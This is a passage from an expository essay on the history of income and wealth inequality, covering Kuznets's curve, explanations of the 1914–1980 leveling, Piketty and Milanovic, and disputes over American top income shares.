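Kuznets's tables are less encouraging than the formula because they allow for inequality within each sector. In the cases he thought most plausible, incomes are more unequal in the cities than on the farms. If the average city income is twice the average farm income, the gap between the top fifth's share of income and the bottom fifth's widens from 28 to 36 percentage points as farming shrinks from 80 to 50 percent of the population. When farming reaches 20 percent, the gap has narrowed only to 34 points.

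The poorest fifth's share of income falls throughout, from 9.3 to 4.9 percent. If city incomes are four times farm incomes, the overall gap peaks sooner and narrows much more, but the poorest fifth's share still falls, from 7.4 to 3.8 percent. As the gap narrows, the gains go to people in the middle.

Whether there is a downswing at all can depend on how one measures inequality. Kanbur uses the mean log deviation, which is the logarithm of average income minus the average of everyone's logarithms, and which is sensitive to very low incomes. By this measure, moving people into the rich sector eventually reduces inequality only if

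inequality within the rich sector − inequality within the poor sector < 1/k − 1 + log k

When k is 2, the right-hand side is 0.19, but the two income distributions Kuznets made up for his sectors differ by 0.23. So in his two-to-one example, inequality by Kanbur's measure rises until everyone has left farming.

In the American and British data, however, the lower groups had gained. Kuznets concluded that incomes must have become more equal within one of the sectors, most likely in the cities, and called this the "major offset" to the effect of people leaving the land. He suggested that early industrial cities were full of newcomers from the countryside or abroad, who were poorly placed to organize or find better work. Later, more of the urban poor had been born in the city and knew how to get ahead there. In democracies they also gained political power, which led to laws that protected them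 and supported their incomes. He gave no figures to support this explanation.

Politics therefore enters the argument twice, in limiting large fortunes and in raising low incomes. *Kuznets at 70*, by Galbraith, Kanbur and colleagues, treats political pressure as one of the theory's two main forces, along with the changing structure of the economy. People who know only the curve tend to remember the move off the farms and forget the politics. Some accounts also credit Kuznets with more optimism than he expressed. *Global Headwinds to Kuznets' Low-Inequality Transformation* (Birdsall, 2025) lists a shrinking wage gap between city and country among Kuznets's reasons for the decline, and describes inequality as returning to its original low level. Kuznets thought the gap had stayed the same or grown, and he never said how far inequality would fall.

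### How a conjecture became a law

Kuznets combined these ideas into what he called a "long swing", in which inequality widens while industry disrupts older ways of making a living, stabilizes for a time, and then narrows. He dated the widening in England to about 1780 to 1850, which includes the stall in wages that Allen later described. He suggested about 1840 to 1890 for the United States and the 1840s to the 1890s for Germany. The narrowing might have begun in the last quarter of the nineteenth century in England, and with the First World War in the other two countries.

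Kuznets had almost no evidence for the rise in inequality. A footnote reports that the top 5 percent's share in Prussia rose from 21 to 25 percent between 1854 and 1875, but he said he did not know enough about the early data to judge whether this was reliable. The arithmetic can produce both the rise and the fall, but his better data, from Britain and the United States, showed only the fall. UNU-WIDER gets this nearly backwards when it describes the rise as based on a few data points and the fall as based only on arithmetic.

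Kuznets described his 1955 paper as "perhaps 5 per cent empirical information and 95 per cent speculation", and thought wishful thinking might have affected some of the speculation. He also warned against assuming that poor countries would repeat the experience of rich ones. In India the top fifth received 55 percent of income in 1949–50, compared with 44 percent in the United States. He thought inequality in such countries might have been widening for decades, because they lacked the rapid growth that had limited top incomes elsewhere and because their governments did little for the poor.

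If these countries did industrialize, Kuznets feared that inequality would first get worse, and that the strain might lead to revolution or authoritarian rule before any leveling began. He did not promise that growth alone would reduce inequality. Still, Fogel reports that Kuznets considered rapid growth and greater equality generally compatible, and thought society would risk instability if the poor did not share fully in the gains.

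Many later readers dropped Kuznets's warnings. Fogel, Fogel and colleagues (2013), in *The Scientific Methods of Simon Kuznets*, think this was partly because he explained his theory with numbers instead of algebra, which led economists to mistake it for an empirical finding. According to Angeles, researchers were calling the curve an "economic law" in 1976 and a "stylized fact" in 1989.

Few poor countries had income data going back far enough to test Kuznets's argument over time, so economists in the 1970s compared poor and rich countries at roughly the same date and looked for an inverted U across them. The weakness of this comparison is the assumption that a poor country today resembles a rich country's past. Kanbur adds that these studies hardly examined the movement of workers between sectors, which was supposed to produce the curve. Finding an inverted U doesn't show that this movement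 caused it. Inequality in China since the mid-1990s does look like an inverted U, but Ravallion (2021) found that the turning points had little to do with people moving to the cities.

The idea had practical consequences. According to Fogel and colleagues, the World Bank turned it into a statistical model for estimating how many people worldwide were poor. Birdsall recalls that the curve reassured development economists because it implied that growth would not leave poor countries with lasting inequality. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, the World Bank focused on reducing poverty through growth and paid little attention to how income was distributed.

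The French economist Thomas Piketty has criticized the theory for encouraging this sort of patience, and argued that inequality fell in rich countries because of particular shocks and policies. Kanbur accepts this as a criticism of much of the later literature but thinks it unfair to the 1955 paper. Kanbur is right about the paper, which treats falling inequality as something to be explained, in large part by politics. But Kuznets did suggest that other countries might see the same rise and fall, and others took up that suggestion.

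Kuznets had taught his students to distrust such generalizations. According to Fogel and colleagues, one of his examples was the biologist Raymond Pearl, who found that fruit flies in a closed container multiplied along an S-shaped curve, fitted the same curve to human populations and declared it a law. Kuznets pointed out that Pearl had about a dozen observations or fewer for each country, and that some part of an S-shaped curve will fit almost any steady growth. In 1972 he was still cautious about prediction. Fogel (1987), in *Some Notes on the Scientific Methods of Simon Kuznets*, quotes him as saying that economists had no "tested generalization" precise enough to predict a country's growth, or even how the structure of its economy would change as it grew.

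## Why incomes and wealth leveled between 1914 and 1980

The leveling that Kuznets tried to explain in his 1954 address continued for about another 25 years. Economists have since assembled long-run data on wealth as well as income. Waldenström (2021), in *Wealth and History*, compared France, Germany, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The richest 1 percent in these countries owned 50 to 70 percent of private wealth around 1910 and 20 to 30 percent by the 1970s. Their share has stayed near that level in Europe, but in the United States it has climbed to almost 40 percent by some estimates, which are higher than the Federal Reserve's.

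Most economists agree that the top share fell. They disagree about whether war and taxes broke up the old fortunes or whether millions of other people caught up, and about how much unions and schools contributed.

### War, inflation and the crash of 1929

The best-known account is Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014). By the economist Jeffrey Frankel's summary, the book attributes the fall in inequality between 1914 and 1950 to the destruction of capital in two world wars, inflation, the stock market crash of 1929, and a political movement in the 1930s and 1940s toward bigger government and progressive taxes. Piketty expects wealth to concentrate without such shocks, because the return on wealth usually exceeds the economy's growth rate.

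Bombing caused only part of the loss of wealth. Inflation also ruined people who had lent money at fixed interest. If prices quadruple, a family living on government bonds loses three-quarters of its purchasing power, while the real value of a farmer's mortgage debt falls by the same proportion.

Albers, Bartels and Schularick (2024), in *Wealth and Its Distribution in Germany, 1895-2021*, combined tax records, household surveys and lists of the rich. They found that the top 1 percent's share of German wealth fell from close to 50 percent in 1895 to 26 percent today, and that nearly all of the fall came between 1914 and 1952. They attribute most of it to the collapse of share prices after the First World War and again in the Depression, and to taxes after the Second World War.

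Some of those taxes fell on wealth itself. France imposed a levy on both wealth and wartime enrichment in 1945. West Germany introduced the *Lastenausgleich* ("burden equalization") in 1952, which took half the value of people's assets in installments over up to 30 years and compensated those who had been bombed out or expelled because of the war. *Taxing Wealth and Enrichment* (2026) notes that the German levy is widely considered a success.

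Estimates of how much wealth the wars destroyed depend on estimates of how much existed beforehand. Piketty and Gabriel Zucman estimated that private wealth in Europe before 1914 was worth six to eight years of national income. Waldenström, drawing on newer studies, puts it at about five. The older British estimate included southern Ireland's wealth but not its income. It also showed wealth falling by more than three years' income between 1913 and 1920, just when the underlying data source changed. If Britain was never that rich, the First World War can't have reduced its wealth by so much. These revisions concern total wealth, however, and the finding that the top 1 percent's share fell still holds.

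Some of Piketty's American figures are even weaker. *One Percent across Two Centuries* found that his series for the richest tenth's share of wealth between 1870 and 1970 was just the top 1 percent's share plus a constant 36 percentage points. The top 1 percent's share is more reliable for the twentieth century, so it is the better series for judging what caused the fall.

### Leveling before industry

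The historian Walter Scheidel thinks the twentieth century fits a much older pattern. In *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality*, an extract from his book *The Great Leveler*, Scheidel (2017) attributes every major leveling on record to four forces: mass-mobilization war, revolution, state collapse, and plague. Most wars had no consistent effect on inequality. To reduce it, a war had to draw in a whole society, as the two world wars did. The collapse of a state could hurt everyone, but it reduced inequality because the rich had more to lose.

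Plague reduced inequality by making labor scarce. It killed workers, sometimes a third or more of them, but left land and buildings intact. Landlords had to compete for the survivors, so wages rose and rents fell. Elites often tried to prevent this by law or force, and often failed.

The formula for income shares in Allen's model of industrial Britain also applies here if land replaces capital. Suppose land earns half of all income, a third of the workers die, and the elasticity of substitution between land and labor is 0.5. Land's share would fall from 50 to 40 percent. If the elasticity were 2, it would rise to 55 percent. Wages would rise in both cases, but workers' share of income rises only if landlords cannot easily substitute land for labor.

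The economic historian Guido Alfani and coauthors have traced preindustrial wealth through property-tax registers, mainly in Italy. Inequality fell after the Black Death of 1348, then rose in most places from about 1450 to 1800, even where the economy was stagnant. The plague of 1630 also devastated northern Italy but did not level wealth in the same way. Alfani argues that rich families had by then learned to use entails, which kept an estate in one piece when its owner died.

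War was not always necessary for inequality to fall. Inequality in Finland fell significantly between 1850 and 1900, mainly because growth reached poorer people. Finland fought no major war of its own in those years, although it suffered a terrible famine in the 1860s.

Chinese records of official pay go back two thousand years. Wu, Tong and Zhou's *Long-term wage inequality in imperial China* converts 25 salary tables into amounts of rice and compares the average pay of scholar-officials with that of peasants.

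| Year | Official class's pay as a multiple of peasants' pay |
|---|---|
| 202 BCE | 2.4 |
| 841 | 16.7 |
| 1644 | 1.8 |
| 1906 | 7.3 |

They attribute the long rise to better farming, which produced a surplus that officials captured, and the later decline to politics. In their account, emperors gained power over their officials, partly by recruiting them through competitive exams, and funded armies with money that might otherwise have gone to officials' salaries.

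This resembles a Kuznets curve, but the ratio mostly tracks what officials were paid, because the study assumes that peasants earned 30 units of rice a year at first and 37 from the late sixth century on. The study leaves out bribes, which other historians think were worse under the Ming and Qing dynasties, when official salaries were low. It also leaves out the emperor. If the pay gap narrowed because he had become strong enough to underpay his officials, power was becoming more concentrated at the same time. Zhou wrote in Asia Times that in periods of war and rebellion, the smaller gap reflected a society in which both rich and poor were worse off.

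Scheidel's argument is most persuasive for the centuries before modern growth. It is hard to test for the period after 1945, because Scheidel treats leveling in countries that stayed at peace as an indirect effect of the world wars and of the fear of communism. Such effects may well have been real, but if every peaceful leveling after 1914 is classed as one of them, no twentieth-century case could be evidence against the theory.

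### Wartime taxes

War also made it easier for governments to tax the rich. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War taxed high incomes much more heavily than countries that did not. They argue that when a government drafts poor men to fight, it has trouble defending low taxes on the rich as fair. People at the time called for the "conscription of wealth".

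According to *Toward a Political History of Capital*, Scheve and Stasavage concluded that universal suffrage and the labor movement had little to do with the adoption of progressive taxes during that war. Piketty's view of wartime taxation draws directly on theirs. If they are right, the voters whom nineteenth-century elites feared would have taxed the rich far less heavily in peacetime.

The American record at first fits the explanation that war drove up taxes. The top rate of income tax rose from 7 percent in 1913 to 77 percent in 1918, then fell to 25 percent by 1925. War alone less easily explains why the top rate stayed around 90 percent through the 1950s. Sweden introduced a progressive income tax in 1903 and extended it to wealth in 1911, both in peacetime, although the early rates were low.

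In a survey of long-run data, Roine and Waldenström found that top shares tended to be lower where top tax rates were high and in democracies. This correlation doesn't establish how much the taxes reduced inequality, because war could have affected both the tax rates and the top shares. Waldenström adds that the largest tax increases of the century fell on wages, which made it harder for ordinary households to save.

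### Unions

American income inequality was low when union membership was high, and vice versa, but for a long time researchers could say little more than that because there was little data on individual union members before 1973. For *Unions and Inequality Over the Twentieth Century*, Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021) recovered about 980,000 responses to opinion surveys going back to 1936, most of them by Gallup.

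Union households earned roughly 11 to 22 percent more (10 to 20 log points) than similar households without a union member. That premium held fairly steady for decades while the membership changed. When union membership peaked at mid-century, union households were much less educated than others and more often nonwhite, so the extra pay went largely to people who would otherwise have earned less than others.

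A third factor, such as a booming factory economy, might still explain the correlation between unions and equality by encouraging both. To address this, Farber and colleagues used two policies that increased union membership: the legalization of unions in 1935, and the rulings of the War Labor Board, which oversaw labor relations during the Second World War. They asked whether inequality fell more where those policies had increased membership the most. Using this and several other methods, they found that unions explain a significant share of the fall in inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s.

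This is some of the best causal evidence for any explanation of the leveling, but it covers only one country and measures income rather than wealth. The wartime changes are also harder to attribute to unions alone, because the War Labor Board controlled wages as well as protecting unions, and the places where unions grew fastest may also have had the most war work. According to an article on Bunk, a history website, nearly 30 percent of workers were union members in 1955, compared with 10.7 percent when the article was written.

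### The race between education and technology

The leading market explanation comes from the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz. In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), they argued that new technology keeps raising the demand for educated workers, and that pay becomes more equal when schools increase the supply of these workers faster than demand grows. The share of American 18-year-olds who had finished high school rose from less than one in ten in 1910 to about half in 1940.

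The core of the argument is an equation for the pay of graduates relative to everyone else:

growth in relative pay = (growth in relative demand − growth in relative supply) ÷ elasticity of substitution between the two groups

Goldin and Katz estimate that the elasticity of substitution between college-educated and high school-educated workers is about 1.6. If technology raises the relative demand for college graduates by 3 percent a year and their relative supply grows by 4 percent, their pay advantage shrinks by about 0.6 percent a year. If demand grows at the same rate but supply grows by only 2 percent, the advantage widens by about 0.6 percent a year.

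The wage premium for graduates can correct itself. When graduates earn much more than other workers, families have a reason to keep their children in school, and the extra graduates bring the premium down. This happens slowly and mostly through public schools, so it depends on voters' support for those schools as well as on wages.

But schooling spread gradually, while American pay became more equal quite suddenly in the 1940s. Unions and wartime wage controls explain that timing better. Union members were less educated than average, so their higher pay also narrowed the gap between educated and uneducated workers. One could easily mistake this for an effect of schooling. Scheidel points out that violent shocks have often changed the returns to education.

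The theory also explains little about the very rich. Much of their income came from property, and an increase in high school graduates would not by itself have reduced a landowner's rents. In their survey, Roine and Waldenström found that inequality fell until about 1980 largely because wealth became less concentrated and capital incomes at the top declined.

### Homes and pensions

Waldenström argues in *Richer and More Equal* (2024) that the rich's share of wealth fell mainly because other people got richer. Around 1900, most wealth consisted of farmland and businesses, and the elite owned most of both. Waldenström's *Position Paper on Wealth inequality and inheritance taxation* (2025) reports that 20 to 30 percent of households owned their homes in 1900, compared with 50 to 70 percent by the late twentieth century. Housing and pension funds grew from about a quarter of private wealth in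 1950 to about three-quarters now.

In this account, democracy, schooling and labor rights raised workers' earnings, which allowed them to save and get mortgages. In an interview with Human Progress, Waldenström called the destruction of capital and the taxation of the rich "relatively unimportant". The 2021 paper is more cautious and describes the effects of both as difficult to identify.

In a sympathetic review of the book for the Independent Institute, Robert Whaples gives average growth rates of wealth per adult for the same six countries.

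| Period | Bottom 90 percent, growth per year | Top 1 percent, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 1950–1980 | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| 1980–2010 | 3.1% | 4.3% |

The figures for 1950 to 1980 support Waldenström. The wealth of the rich grew at a respectable pace, but everyone else's grew faster. In the first row, by contrast, the top's wealth rose by only 8 percent over 40 years, while that of the bottom 90 percent rose 2.4-fold. If the top's wealth had grown by 2.3 percent a year in that period, as it did after 1950, it would have slightly outpaced everyone else's, and the gap would not have narrowed before 1950. War, inflation, the crash and taxes are the obvious possible causes of the near-stagnation of large fortunes over those four decades.

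Waldenström also acknowledges that the richest tenth's share of wealth hardly changed before 1950. The share that the top 1 percent lost in those years went mostly to people just below them, such as well-paid employees who already had some savings. Ownership spread to the broader population later. So his explanation seems right for the second half of the leveling but much less convincing for the first.

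The later leveling of wealth would look larger if standard statistics counted state pensions, which reduce workers' need to save. Counting them would lower the top 1 percent's recent share of wealth from about 35 to 20 percent in the United States and from 20 to 10 percent in Sweden. Including hidden offshore money, by contrast, raises the Swedish share by around four percentage points. Counting pension promises as wealth is debatable, though, because nobody can sell a state pension or use it to buy a company, and a future government can reduce it.

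### Sweden and the countries that fought

Wealth leveled in Sweden even though the country stayed out of both world wars, which suggests that physical destruction was not the cause. Roine and Waldenström (2009) found that Swedish wealth concentration changed little during early industrialization, apart from a slight gain for the top 1 percent, and then fell substantially from about 1910 until the early 1980s. Waldenström also cites Spain, which saw no fighting at home in either world war, but its civil war from 1936 to 1939 makes it a poor example of a country at peace.

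Incomes and wealth leveled in Sweden even though the country was not bombed or occupied. The world wars may still have contributed, because Sweden traded with the countries at war, and in the second war it mobilized its army and raised taxes to pay for it. The collapse of Ivar Kreuger's match and finance empire in 1932 also wiped out some Swedish fortunes in peacetime.

Top shares fell similarly across countries, but the rich fared very differently. Waldenström estimates that the wealth of Sweden's top 1 percent grew 8-fold between 1910 and 2010, while the bottom 90 percent's grew 54-fold. In France the top 1 percent's wealth grew only 3-fold, and in Britain it did not grow appreciably. The timing also differed. Germany's leveling was almost complete by 1952, before most of the postwar growth in homes and pensions, but Sweden's continued for another 30 years.

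No single explanation fits all of these countries. Wider ownership explains much of the leveling in Sweden, where fortunes kept growing but other people's wealth grew faster. In Germany, shocks and postwar taxes explain most of it. Waldenström concedes that the wars may have had lasting effects on total wealth in Germany and France. Both explanations probably apply to Britain, since the wealth of the richest didn't grow for a century while ordinary people's wealth multiplied.

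### Which causes were self-correction

Neither the wars nor the plagues count as self-correction, even if the wars resulted partly from the intolerable inequality before 1914, as Piketty (2025) suggests in *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later*.

A stock market crash can originate in the market itself, because a boom that enriches shareholders can cause one. But Scheidel finds that economic crises usually affect inequality only briefly. The fall in German share prices affected inequality for so long because two crashes came close together, amid wars and heavy taxes.

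Schooling is the strongest candidate for self-correction, because when educated workers earn much more than others, more people get an education, which later narrows the pay gap. The growth of unions in the 1930s is also a good candidate, since workers organized and an elected Congress protected their right to do so. The case is weaker for the 1940s, when much of the growth in union membership depended on a wartime agency.

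Home ownership and pensions spread through markets and elections, but it is less clear that earlier concentration caused this spread. It would count as self-correction to the extent that unequal societies extended the vote and workers' rights under pressure from people who lacked them, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. The wars also contributed to this spread. Scheidel credits them with advancing the vote, unions and the welfare state, and in the United States the GI Bill helped veterans of the Second World War buy homes.

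All three of these peaceful causes depended on employers needing workers. A union can bargain only if a strike would hurt the employer, and a diploma raises pay only if someone is hiring. Home and pension ownership depended most directly on wages, because people had to save before they could own. Whaples reports that American wealth grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1890 and 2010, with saving accounting for 2.9 points. British workers during the Industrial Revolution saved almost nothing, so rising asset prices would have done little for them. Someone who already owns a house or shares could still gain after wages disappeared, but a person starting with nothing would have no income to save unless the government or someone else provided it.

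Progressive taxation is the exception, because a government can tax profits and pay out the money whether or not anyone has a job. But if Scheve and Stasavage are right, the rich accepted very high taxes because the state was asking millions of ordinary men to fight, and a government with automated weapons might not need so many soldiers.

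## The rise in inequality after 1980 and the revisions of Kuznets's curve

Around 1980, inequality in most rich countries began to rise again, which Kuznets's inverted U did not predict. Better data from poorer countries also undermined the curve as a general rule about growth. Piketty concluded that politics had brought inequality down and would have to do so again. The economist Branko Milanovic kept the curve and added a second one.

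### Why comparing countries at one date misled

The studies of the 1970s treated poor and rich countries as stages in the history of a single country, which could produce a misleading curve. The World Bank economists Klaus Deininger and Lyn Squire (1997) put typical Gini coefficients at 0.35 to 0.40 in East and South Asia, 0.45 to 0.50 in Latin America, and around 0.30 in the rich countries of the OECD. Because much of Asia was poor and much of Latin America had middling incomes, a chart of inequality against income in these regions would show an inverted U even if inequality had never changed in any of them. Sub-Saharan Africa, poor and about as unequal as Latin America, did not fit the pattern.

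Many of the underlying numbers were also unreliable. Some surveys covered only cities, and in Peru the Gini was 0.42 in the cities but 0.32 in the countryside. Others counted only wages or taxable income, which typically raised the Gini by about 0.15, so inequality appeared to fall when a country switched from counting wages to counting all income. Some early figures were guesses based on the income distributions of countries at a similar stage of development, which meant researchers had assumed the relationship they were trying to test.

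Deininger and Squire threw out such data and were left with 58 countries that had at least four comparable observations, enough to follow each country over time. In almost 90 percent of cases they found no evidence of a Kuznets curve. Their data covered only about 30 years, which might be too short for a full rise and fall. But if the curve held, inequality should at least have been rising in poor countries and falling in rich ones, and few countries showed any steady trend. Inequality rose in 43 periods of growth about ten years long and fell in 45. The income of the poorest fifth rose in more than 85 percent of the periods they studied.

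In *New Ways of Looking at Old Issues* (1998), Deininger and Squire concluded that data following countries over time gave "little support for the Kuznets hypothesis". But four observations per country can easily miss a slow rise and fall in inequality, and other economists got conflicting results from the same data. Rati Ram found a U-shaped curve in 1997, and Robert Barro found an inverted U in 2000. The tests are good evidence that inequality doesn't follow Kuznets's curve in every growing country, but much weaker evidence about whether the forces he described ever operate.

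Deininger and Squire found that unequal ownership of land held back growth. Of 15 developing countries with a land Gini above 0.70, only two grew by more than 2.5 percent a year between 1960 and 1992. Poor voters may have imposed taxes that discouraged investment, but the data did not show the higher taxes and lower investment in unequal democracies that this would imply. A more likely explanation was that families without land could not borrow to pay for school, because banks lend against property. Countries with very unequal land ownership had less schooling on average. Schooling can narrow pay gaps, as Goldin and Katz argued for the United States, but only if people without property can get it.

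### An uneven rise in rich countries

According to Milanovic, income inequality started rising in the late 1970s in nearly all developed countries. Top income shares rose much more in the United States and Britain than in Japan or most of continental Europe. Waldenström's figures for wealth show a similar split between the United States and Europe.

Companies in all these countries could buy the same computers and sell in the same world markets, so technology and trade cannot easily explain the differences. Piketty goes further in his 2025 essay on the tenth anniversary of *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, writing that inequality "is not economic or technological" but mostly a matter of politics and institutions. The essay does not discuss AI, but on this view AI's effect on inequality would depend on laws about property, taxes and schooling. The differences between countries do suggest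 that policy matters a great deal. Yet inequality rose almost everywhere at about the same time, as one would expect if technology or trade were also pushing it up.

Kuznets had expected democracies to limit top incomes. Piketty argues that they failed to do so after 1980 because voters divided along new lines. From the 1950s to the 1980s, people with less education, less income or less wealth tended to vote for the left, and elections were largely about redistribution. Since then, university graduates have moved to the left, while people with high incomes and large fortunes have stayed on the right. Elections have become less about redistribution, and fewer poor people vote. In France, the political gap between poor voters in big cities and those in small towns and the countryside is as wide as it was around 1900.

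This may be partly because the left had already won public schooling, pensions and health insurance in most Western countries. Piketty thinks that explanation is too mechanical, and that parties could unite poor voters again because they have done it before. But if he is right about the past 40 years, rising inequality does not automatically produce a majority for reducing it.

### How fortunes grow when r exceeds g

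Piketty's best-known explanation for concentrated wealth compares r, the return on wealth, with g, the growth rate of the economy. Suppose a fortune earns 5 percent a year, and its owner reinvests four-fifths of that and spends the rest. The fortune then grows by 4 percent a year. If the economy grows by 1.5 percent a year,

size of the fortune relative to the economy after 30 years = (1.04 ÷ 1.015) raised to the power 30 ≈ 2.1 times its starting size

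So the fortune roughly doubles relative to the economy in one generation, even if its owner never works. Small changes in the assumptions can cancel the gain.

| What happens over the 30 years | Fortune relative to the economy, if it starts at 1 |
|---|---|
| The owner reinvests four-fifths of the return | 2.1 |
| The owner reinvests only 30 percent of it | 1.0 |
| The state taxes the return at 30 percent, and the owner reinvests four-fifths of the rest | 1.5 |
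| A crash halves the fortune once | 1.0 |
| Two heirs divide it at the end | 1.0 each |
| The economy grows by 4 percent a year instead of 1.5 | 1.0 |

Spending limits the growth of small fortunes more than large ones. For a fortune to grow as fast as the economy, its owner has to reinvest a fraction g/r of the return, which is 30 percent in this example. Someone with $1 million gets $50,000 a year and may well spend most of it. Someone with $1 billion gets $50 million and would have to spend more than $35 million a year for the fortune to fall behind the economy.

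Dividing an estate does less to break up fortunes if rich people marry each other. If two children each inherit half and both marry someone with an equal inheritance, each new household is as rich as the parents were. Families break up their wealth only by having many children or by marrying people with less.

Even when r exceeds g, the top share does not have to rise. If everyone with any savings earned 5 percent and reinvested four-fifths of it, total wealth would double relative to the economy, but nobody's share of it would change. Piketty acknowledges this in a footnote to his essay. For r minus g to produce very concentrated wealth, the rich must also save a larger part of their income than other people or earn higher returns. Both are plausible, but they are additional assumptions, so r and g alone are not enough to predict how unequal a society will become.

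### Milanovic's second Kuznets curve

Milanovic argued in *Global Inequality* (2016) that Kuznets saw one of several waves of inequality. In the second modern wave, workers moved from factories, where many people did similar jobs, into services, where skills and pay vary much more. The shift made it harder for them to organize. Globalization hurt the middle class in rich countries and put pressure on governments to cut taxes on capital and on highly skilled people, since both can move abroad.

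Milanovic doubted that inequality would soon fall in the United States, for four reasons:

- Capital's share of income is rising, and capital income is extremely concentrated, with a Gini above 0.90.
- The people with the highest pay are increasingly also those with the most capital income.
- Rich and educated people marry each other.
- Money has become more important in politics, which lets the rich write rules in their own favor.

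He still expected the second peak to be lower than the first. British inequality at its earlier peak was about as high as South Africa's is now, and rich countries have since introduced unemployment benefits and state pensions.

Milanovic thought several forces might eventually bring inequality down. Voters might change policy, and workers might come to own more shares. Innovators' economic rents, the extra income they earn while they have few competitors, might shrink. Firms might also develop technology that helps less skilled workers, because this becomes more profitable as skilled labor gets more expensive.

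This last force would be self-correction through markets. AI tools that help the weakest writers most, as in the experiment Barr cited, seem to fit this description well. But a tool that makes skilled workers cheaper to replace can also shift income from them to the tool's owners. Pay could then become more equal while the capital share, the first item on Milanovic's list, kept rising.

Milanovic also faults Kuznets for overlooking war. He finds the omission puzzling because Kuznets worked for the US government's planning agency during the Second World War and must have seen how taxes, rationing and price controls narrowed income gaps. Milanovic hopes people will avoid reducing inequality through war, but his theory does not rule it out.

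### Whether waves can be predicted

Milanovic wrote that the rise would be very hard to reverse over the next generation, but he thought peaceful forces would ultimately reverse it. He did not say when or at what level of inequality this would happen, so even several more decades of rising inequality would not prove him wrong. His claim that the second peak would be lower than the first is easier to test, but only once inequality has clearly peaked.

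The length of a wave is also hard to estimate from so few examples. Most rich countries have completed no more than one rise and fall since industrialization. Milanovic and other researchers have found earlier waves, but he attributes those to epidemics and wars. If plague ended one wave and unions and taxes helped end another, we can infer little from them about what would end the next.

Peter Turchin, a historian of long cycles, argues in a blog post about a lecture by Milanovic that inequality does not always grow, because otherwise one person would have ended up with all the wealth after 5,000 years of complex societies. He infers that some feedback may bring inequality down when it gets too high. He calls Piketty's theory "a bit of a Deus ex Machina explanation" because it relies on wars and depressions that happen to come along.

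Turchin is right that something has stopped every rise in inequality so far. But wars, plagues and the collapse of states could have done so without any feedback from inequality, and if inequality helped to cause a war that then reduced it, that would be feedback but not self-correction. Inequality might also level off at a very high level, as in Trammell's imagined economy. So Turchin's argument gives little reason to expect a peaceful decline.

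The criticism also fits Piketty's recent work poorly. In the 2025 essay, he attributes much of the fall in inequality to unions, revolts and political parties, and treats the world wars as partly a result of earlier inequality. He now sees a long movement toward equality since the late eighteenth century, and considers the world more equal in the 2020s than in 1950 or 1900. He is tempted to believe that this movement will continue, but only if people organize. In his view, forces such as r minus g "can only be defeated by equally powerful countervailing institutions".

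### The dispute over American top incomes

Economists disagree about how much American income inequality has risen since 1960. Brookings' *Measuring income inequality* compares two estimates of the top 1 percent's share of income after taxes and government transfers.

| Estimate | 1960 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman | 9% | 15% |
| Gerald Auten and David Splinter | 8% | 9% |

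Both teams try to divide up all of national income, but a growing part of it does not appear on individual tax returns. They have to decide who received that part, which includes income people hide from the tax authorities.

A made-up example shows how much the distribution of income missing from tax returns can matter. Suppose tax returns cover 60 percent of national income, and the top 1 percent gets 18 percent of reported income. Its share of national income is 18 percent if it also gets 18 percent of the missing income, but 12.8 percent if it gets only 5 percent.

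In *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), Auten, of the US Treasury, and Splinter, of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, argue that tax returns alone distort the picture of inequality because tax rules and society have changed. After their corrections, the top 1 percent's share of pre-tax income is lower than in other studies and has risen less since 1980. Higher government transfers and more progressive taxes offset much of the remaining increase.

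In *Comment on Auten and Splinter (2023)*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2023) reply that nobody disputes that income reported on tax returns has become much more concentrated, so Auten and Splinter can get a flat trend only by assuming that income not reported on tax returns has become much more equal. In a later comment, also titled *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), they report that generous depreciation rules exempt a growing amount of partnership income from tax, and that Auten and Splinter wrongly assigned this income to sole proprietors, who are much less rich than partners.

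The largest source of disagreement is unreported income. Random audits miss about two-thirds of the income that people are thought to hide. John Iselin and Daniel Reck, who belong to neither team, conclude in their *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"* (2024) that Auten and Splinter's results depend on an assumption about how well those audits detect evasion.

Auten and Splinter answered some of the earlier criticism in a statement on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2023). They wrote that other assumptions make little difference to the top 1 percent's share of income, and that they had already accounted for depreciation. They also consider their results broadly consistent with growing concentration of wealth. Equitable Growth's *New research doesn't overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality* argues that this is implausible, since the top 1 percent's share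 of wealth in the Federal Reserve's household survey rose by 7.5 percentage points between 1989 and 2019. But wealth could have become more concentrated without a similar rise in the top 1 percent's share of income, because national income leaves out most capital gains.

Economists also dispute the size of the earlier fall in inequality. Vincent Geloso and coauthors argue in *How Pronounced Is the U-Curve?* (2022) that the standard estimates overstate top incomes before the Second World War. If so, American inequality started lower and fell less.

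If Piketty and colleagues are right, the top 1 percent's share has grown by two-thirds since 1960, and neither markets nor politics has stopped it. If Auten and Splinter are right, taxes and transfers have kept the top share roughly flat, which would be mild self-correction through politics. If Geloso and coauthors are also right, the American decline that Kuznets tried to explain was smaller than his evidence suggested. Criticisms of Auten and Splinter's work make it doubtful that the top share stayed completely flat, but it may have risen less than Piketty and colleagues estimate. None of these series shows the top share falling substantially since 1980, and the evidence that wealth has become more concentrated does not depend on any of them.

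### The latest American wealth shares

The top 1 percent held 30.8 percent of household wealth in the third quarter of 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's quarterly estimates (FRED, *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*, 2026). Their share reached a record 32.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Beren reports the other groups' shares for that quarter.

| Households | Share of US household wealth |
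|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 15.0% |
| Rest of the top 1% | 17.5% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% |
| Bottom half | 2.3% |

The bottom half held 3.5 percent of wealth in 1989 and 4.1 percent at its peak in 1992. Because most of its wealth was in mortgaged homes, its share fell below 1 percent after the housing crash and has only partly recovered. The top 1 percent own about half of all stocks and mutual funds. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reports that wealth inequality had leveled off for several years before three years of strong stock market gains pushed it up again.

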